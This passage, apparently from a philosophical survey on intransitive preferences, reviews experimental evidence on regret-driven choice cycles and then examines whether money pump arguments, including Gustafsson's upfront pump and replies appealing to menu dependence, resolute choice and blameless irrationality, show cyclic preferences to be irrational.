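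The layout of the questions could also explain this result. The display listed the £8 prize twice, for tickets 1 to 30 and 31 to 60, when people chose between £18 and £8, but only once, for tickets 1 to 60, when they chose between £8 and £4. People tend to give an outcome more weight when its event appears in parts, a tendency called event-splitting. This would make the £8 gamble look better against £18 than against £4, and so push people towards the predicted cycle even if regret played no part.

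Starmer and Sugden tested this by showing another group a display that split each prize in the same way throughout. The cycles remained, at 11.1% and 3.3%, so the two concluded that event-splitting was not the cause. Humphrey was less sure, because fewer people in the second group took the £8 over the £18, even though that choice looked identical in both displays. The groups may therefore have differed in their attitudes to risk. His own experiment found some evidence of event-splitting, but also significant cycles that event-splitting could not explain. He concluded that regret theory combined with effects of presentation fitted the results best.

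All these experiments gave everyone the same gambles, which might suit only a few people's preferences. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, designed the gambles for each person. For each of 54 students, they found a series of sums of money in which every step up counted equally. They then measured whether a larger difference counted for more than its steps combined. It did for 35 of the 50 students they kept in the analysis. They used each student's sums to build 14 sets of three gambles. In many of the choices, one gamble was two steps better in one state and the other was one step better in each of two states, as in the table of A, B and C.

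Only 6% to 20% of students cycled in each of the 14 sets. Tossing a coin for every choice would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The predicted cycle was not generally more common than its opposite. When Baillon and colleagues simulated students who followed regret theory but made errors, the rate of cycling was always above 25%, and about 50% under realistic assumptions. Prospect theory, which lets people weigh probabilities unevenly but still gives each option its own value, predicted the real choices better. Among the students whose measurements departed most clearly from expected utility, those with stronger regret aversion were more likely to show the predicted cycle, which gives regret theory some support. But none of these students cycled in more than three sets.

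Some of the cycles in all these studies must be slips. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, students who repeated one of the final choices gave the same answer only 73% of the time. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, had 127 students choose four times between each pair of three options: a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50 and a sure $37. Only one student gave the same cycle every time. Their experiment was designed to test other theories and did not tie the gambles to shared states, so it is only indirect evidence against regret theory. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed earlier data and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences.

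Even if cycles were common, that would not make them rational. Fishburn observes that experimenters can get people to violate virtually any principle of choice by how they frame the question, and few people would conclude that all those violations are reasonable. The rarity of cycles does not refute him either, since he claims only that a reasonable person could have them.

The experiments are more useful for finding out why people cycle. Someone who cycles because of regret can point to something she cares about, and we can ask whether it is a good reason. If she cycles because one display listed £8 twice, she has no such reason and would probably change her answers if she saw both displays side by side.

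## Does a money pump prove irrationality, even against someone who plans ahead?

Anand defends intransitive preferences mainly by attacking the arguments against them. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) counts three arguments for transitivity that Anand tried to rebut.

One argument treats intransitive preferences as a mistake in logic. Anand replies that they involve no contradiction unless we assume that a person's preferences stay the same when the available options change. Without that assumption, each preference in a cycle describes a different situation, with a different pair of options available.

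Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 story about Mr. S, gave another argument. He thought that we couldn't make sense of measuring length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, and that we should interpret "preferred to" in the same way. Anand compares preference to sport. A low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top team, even though it loses to teams that the top team beats, so an intelligible relation between pairs can be cyclic. But unlike a team, which never has to choose among its opponents, a person with cyclic preferences has to choose among her options.

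Anand objects to the money pump because what might happen to someone doesn't settle what rationality requires. Gustafsson tries to connect the two with his principle that rational preferences never force anyone into an irrational act. If a rational person with intransitive preferences can keep both her preferences and her money, the pump fails and Anand is right about it. If she can't, Anand must reject Gustafsson's principle or deny that paying is irrational.

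### A circle of runners

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that the classic pump doesn't work when an option's worth depends on the alternative. In an example they borrow, runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Someone betting on races between two of them should back A against B, B against C, and C against A.

Suppose a bettor has backed A against B. A trader offers to switch her bet to C for a small fee, because C usually beats A. She refuses, since C isn't in the race. The trader could offer her a different race. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time, she might pay to bet on C against A. But she would then stop, because no other race gives her a better chance of winning.

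Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that a person whose choices depend on regret is safe from the money pump for similar reasons. This is less convincing, because the trader can take a ticket for one gamble, hand over a ticket for another and charge for the swap, whereas he can't replace A with C and leave the race as it was.

The runners example also gives little support to defenders of cyclic preferences, because the bettor always wants the best chance of winning, and that preference is transitive. Bar-Hillel and Margalit themselves suggest that perhaps only choices, never preferences, are cyclic.

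### When two outcomes count as one

The bettor's preferences no longer form a circle once we treat "C against A" and "C against B" as different bets. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) uses the same method on one of Temkin's arguments. In Voorhoeve's simplified version, we can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Many philosophers would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but would save the one rather than help the billions.

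Voorhoeve explains these judgments with a principle about claims. We should add up people's claims to help, but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The billions' claims count against a considerable impairment but not against a death. Helping the billions is therefore two different outcomes, depending on whether their claims count. The ranking, from best to worst, is:

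1. helping the billions when their claims count;
2. helping the 10,000;
3. saving the one;
4. helping the billions when their claims don't count.

This ranking is not circular. Temkin objects that transitivity then loses much of its value, because we can no longer find the best option by comparing fixed options two at a time. Voorhoeve answers that we can still do this once we know which options are available. If we could help any one of the three groups, the billions' claims would not count, and we should help the 10,000.

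But someone could redescribe any cycle in this way. The job candidate could say that "A when the alternative is B" differs from "A when the alternative is C", and her preferences would no longer form a cycle. Levy repeats the philosopher John Broome's warning that if redescription can explain away every apparent cycle, nobody can violate the ban on cycles, and the ban is empty. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, adds that transitivity also loses its use. If every option carries a label naming its rival, the B that loses to A is a different option from the B that beats C, so nothing follows about how A compares with C.

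Gustafsson therefore proposes a limit. We should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. In the example of home, Rome and the mountains, cowardice makes an outcome different because a rational person may care about it, but the mere fact that Rome was on the list does not.

By this rule, Voorhoeve's redescription is legitimate if a rational person may care whether the billions' claims count. Redescription is harder to apply to the pain spectrum, because a year of torture hurts just as much whatever the alternative was. Voorhoeve argues instead that our judgments about that case are unreliable, partly because a series with very small steps would have to be absurdly long. If each step lowered the pain by one unit out of about 600 and doubled its duration, the last pain would go on for longer than the universe has existed.

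Gustafsson's rule can't settle the dispute with regret theorists by itself. To apply it, we must already know what a rational person may care about, and regret theorists think she may care about what she gave up.

### Inconsistent but safe

Whether inconsistent people can avoid money pumps also depends on what counts as a pump. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden argued that what money pumps prove remained unsettled because there was no suitable framework, and they formally defined invulnerability to them. Invulnerability alone is a low standard, since a person who refuses every trade can't be pumped. Cubitt and Sugden also formulated a requirement they called maximal opportunism, and showed that behaviour can meet both standards without satisfying any of the usual consistency assumptions.

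With two further conditions, maximal opportunism does require consistent choices. A person's choices must then fit a single ranking of the options and obey the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose an option whether or not an event happens should choose it before finding out. Anyone who derives these standards from the danger of being pumped therefore has to defend the two extra conditions too.

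Other definitions give a different result. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defines two kinds of money pump, and a consumer avoids each kind exactly when she maximises utility in a corresponding sense. The amount of money someone could extract from her measures how far she is from maximising.

Cubitt and Sugden's result shows that some inconsistent behaviour is safe. It doesn't follow that a person with cyclic preferences will behave safely if she acts on those preferences and plans ahead.

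### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson designed his upfront money pump for someone who plans ahead. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean announces his offers in advance. If she accepts any of them, the trading stops.

1. She can pay a small fee to keep A, which leaves her with A-minus.
2. If she declines, she can swap A for B.
3. If she declines again, she can swap A for C.

If she declines all three offers, she keeps A for free.

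She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she also prefers A-minus to B. She reasons by backward induction, starting with the third offer, where she would swap A for C. Declining the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B, so she would accept B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A-minus, so she pays the fee immediately.

Foresight protected her from the standard pump, but here it makes her pay. A candidate who treated each offer as the only one would refuse the fee, refuse B, and then swap A for C without paying.

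If adding a penny to every option would not change the agent's preferences, Gustafsson can also extend the series of offers until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had already designed a pump that uses a persistent exploiter and works on people with foresight. Gustafsson describes a version in which the dean repeats any offer that the candidate rejects, up to three offers in all. Backward induction leads the candidate to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A-minus.

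But this reasoning assumes that she would choose rationally even after making a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first swap, she would then choose badly and end up with C. If she declined it, she would end up with B, which she prefers to C. Accepting would then be a mistake, and it is hard to insist that she must expect to choose well after making one. Her pessimism is consistent, and it leads her to decline the first swap and so avoid the pump.

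The upfront pump avoids this problem because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson's proof has two steps:

- Suppose she could decline the first two offers without making a mistake. She would still be rational at the third offer, so she would take C. But she could foresee this at the second offer, where she prefers B to C, so declining B would have been a mistake.
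- Suppose she could decline the first offer without making a mistake. She would still be rational at the second, where we now know that she should take B. But she could foresee this at the first offer, where she prefers A-minus to B, so declining would have been a mistake.

She therefore has to pay. The proof assumes only that, as long as she has made no mistakes, she stays rational and trusts herself to do so. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes another series of choices in which backward induction leads such a person to defeat herself.

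The candidate might object that she could never really have kept A, because she couldn't make her later self refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, which are the reason she can't rely on herself to keep A.

### Which replies survive

Several of the defenders' replies work only against the standard pump. Temkin says that it can be irrational to act repeatedly on intransitive preferences, but in this pump the candidate makes only one trade. Loomes and Sugden's guarantee against bankruptcy doesn't rule out her single payment. Fishburn's lottery doesn't help her at the third offer, because she prefers C to A and so prefers C to any lottery between them.

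Rachels, like Loomes and Sugden, can give a better reply by appealing to menu dependence. The dean's scheme would fail if the candidate could refuse C at the third offer. But B is no longer available by then, and she must reject separability to refuse C because she could once have had B.

She could use menu dependence earlier instead. At the first offer she has not yet turned down any option, so she can consider A, A-minus, B and C together without rejecting separability. A-minus is a poor choice from that set, because A beats both A-minus and everything that A-minus beats. She could therefore refuse to pay, on the principle of avoiding any path that may end in something she wouldn't have chosen from the full set. Gustafsson calls this self-regulation. She would then accept B at the second offer and avoid being pumped.

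Gustafsson replies that his proof still applies to an agent who plans ahead. She knows that refusing the fee will leave her with B, and she prefers A-minus to B. She can answer that she prefers A-minus to B only when those are the only two options. But Gustafsson also has a money pump designed for people who regulate themselves this way.

Suppose the candidate holds a ticket that will give her A, B or C, each with a one-in-three chance. The dean offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her the contract she prefers to the one she drew, for a larger fee. She knows she would accept. Whether she pays now or later, she has an equal chance of ending up with each contract, and paying now is cheaper.

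Self-regulation doesn't help her here because both paths lead to something she wouldn't have chosen from the full set of plans. She would rather keep the ticket and pay nothing, but to do that she must refuse the swap after the draw, when she prefers the contract on offer even at its price.

### Sticking to a plan

She might refuse it because she had planned to. This is resolute choice, which means following a plan even where one would choose differently without it. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* recommends this strategy, saying that a person should look at all the possible endings, choose one in which nobody has pumped her, and stick to the plan that leads there. In the upfront pump, she could plan to decline every offer and keep A.

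Gustafsson asks how the plan is supposed to make her refuse C at the third offer. If she acts against her own preference, he thinks she is irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she avoids the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them.

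The plan might make it impossible for her to accept C, but Gustafsson replies that people can usually break their plans. If she could bind herself, doing so would be an extra option missing from the dean's schedule, and we could add it at a price that made it unattractive.

Or she might care about keeping to her plans, so that "A as planned" is better for her than "C by breaking the plan". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because merely having made a decision gives her no reason to stand by it. He also rejects a special preference for not being pumped, arguing that once she can no longer keep A for free, the lost chance is a sunk cost.

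The best answer to Gustafsson is that he judges each choice separately, while a resolute person judges whole plans. She prefers the plan of keeping A to the plan of paying for it, and she ends up better off by following it. Gustafsson replies that this is a reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer applies at the third offer, where her alternative is C, which she prefers to A. But this reply will persuade only someone who already thinks that the remaining options settle what she should do, which the resolute person denies.

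The cycle itself still causes her a problem, because no plan is best. She must refuse C at the third offer to keep A, refuse B at the second to get C, or refuse A-minus at the first to get B. Each plan saves her the fee but requires her to turn down something she prefers to what she will get. Someone with transitive preferences would never have to do this in the upfront pump.

### Losing without being at fault

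Baumann defends cyclic preferences with the example of Fred, whose lunch options are a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca for $6. He barely notices a difference of $2, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But he does mind a difference of $4, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

In Baumann's illustration, each step up to a better meal gains 0.3 for taste and loses 0.001 for cost. Going from the saltimbocca back to the pizza loses 0.6 for taste but gains 0.799 for cost, so every move around the circle is an improvement. Baumann thinks Fred can't do any better, given what matters to him, and so isn't irrational. Baumann would not defend a cycle based on taste alone.

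Baumann first replies to the money pump that a rational person would refuse to trade once he saw what was going on. The upfront pump defeats this reply, since Fred pays because he sees what is going on. Baumann also objects that the argument assumes people can always avoid intransitive preferences, and so assumes that transitivity is a requirement of rationality. But Gustafsson relies on separability, backward induction and the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and does not use transitivity as a premise.

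Menu dependence does not help Fred much either, because Baumann thinks people can compare only two options at a time. Baumann says that when Fred faces all three meals, he should just pick one. But in the upfront pump Fred has a clear preference at every step, so he never reaches a point where he could simply pick.

Baumann's last reply survives. He says that even if the pump shows Fred is irrational in some sense, the irrationality is blameless and inevitable, provided there are independent reasons to accept Fred's preferences. In *Money Pumps*, Sobel takes a similar view of a man named George, whose cyclic preferences he considers reasonable. George can use backward induction to escape an ordinary pump, but not the one Rabinowicz designed. Resolute choice would save him from that one, and Sobel regards George's inability to choose resolutely as a misfortune rather than a fault.

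Both replies allow a person to have good reasons for preferences that will cost him money. But Baumann set out to show that Fred is not irrational at all, and his reply gives up part of that claim. Sobel's reply depends on rejecting Gustafsson's principle that George's preferences are at fault if they would force him to pay.
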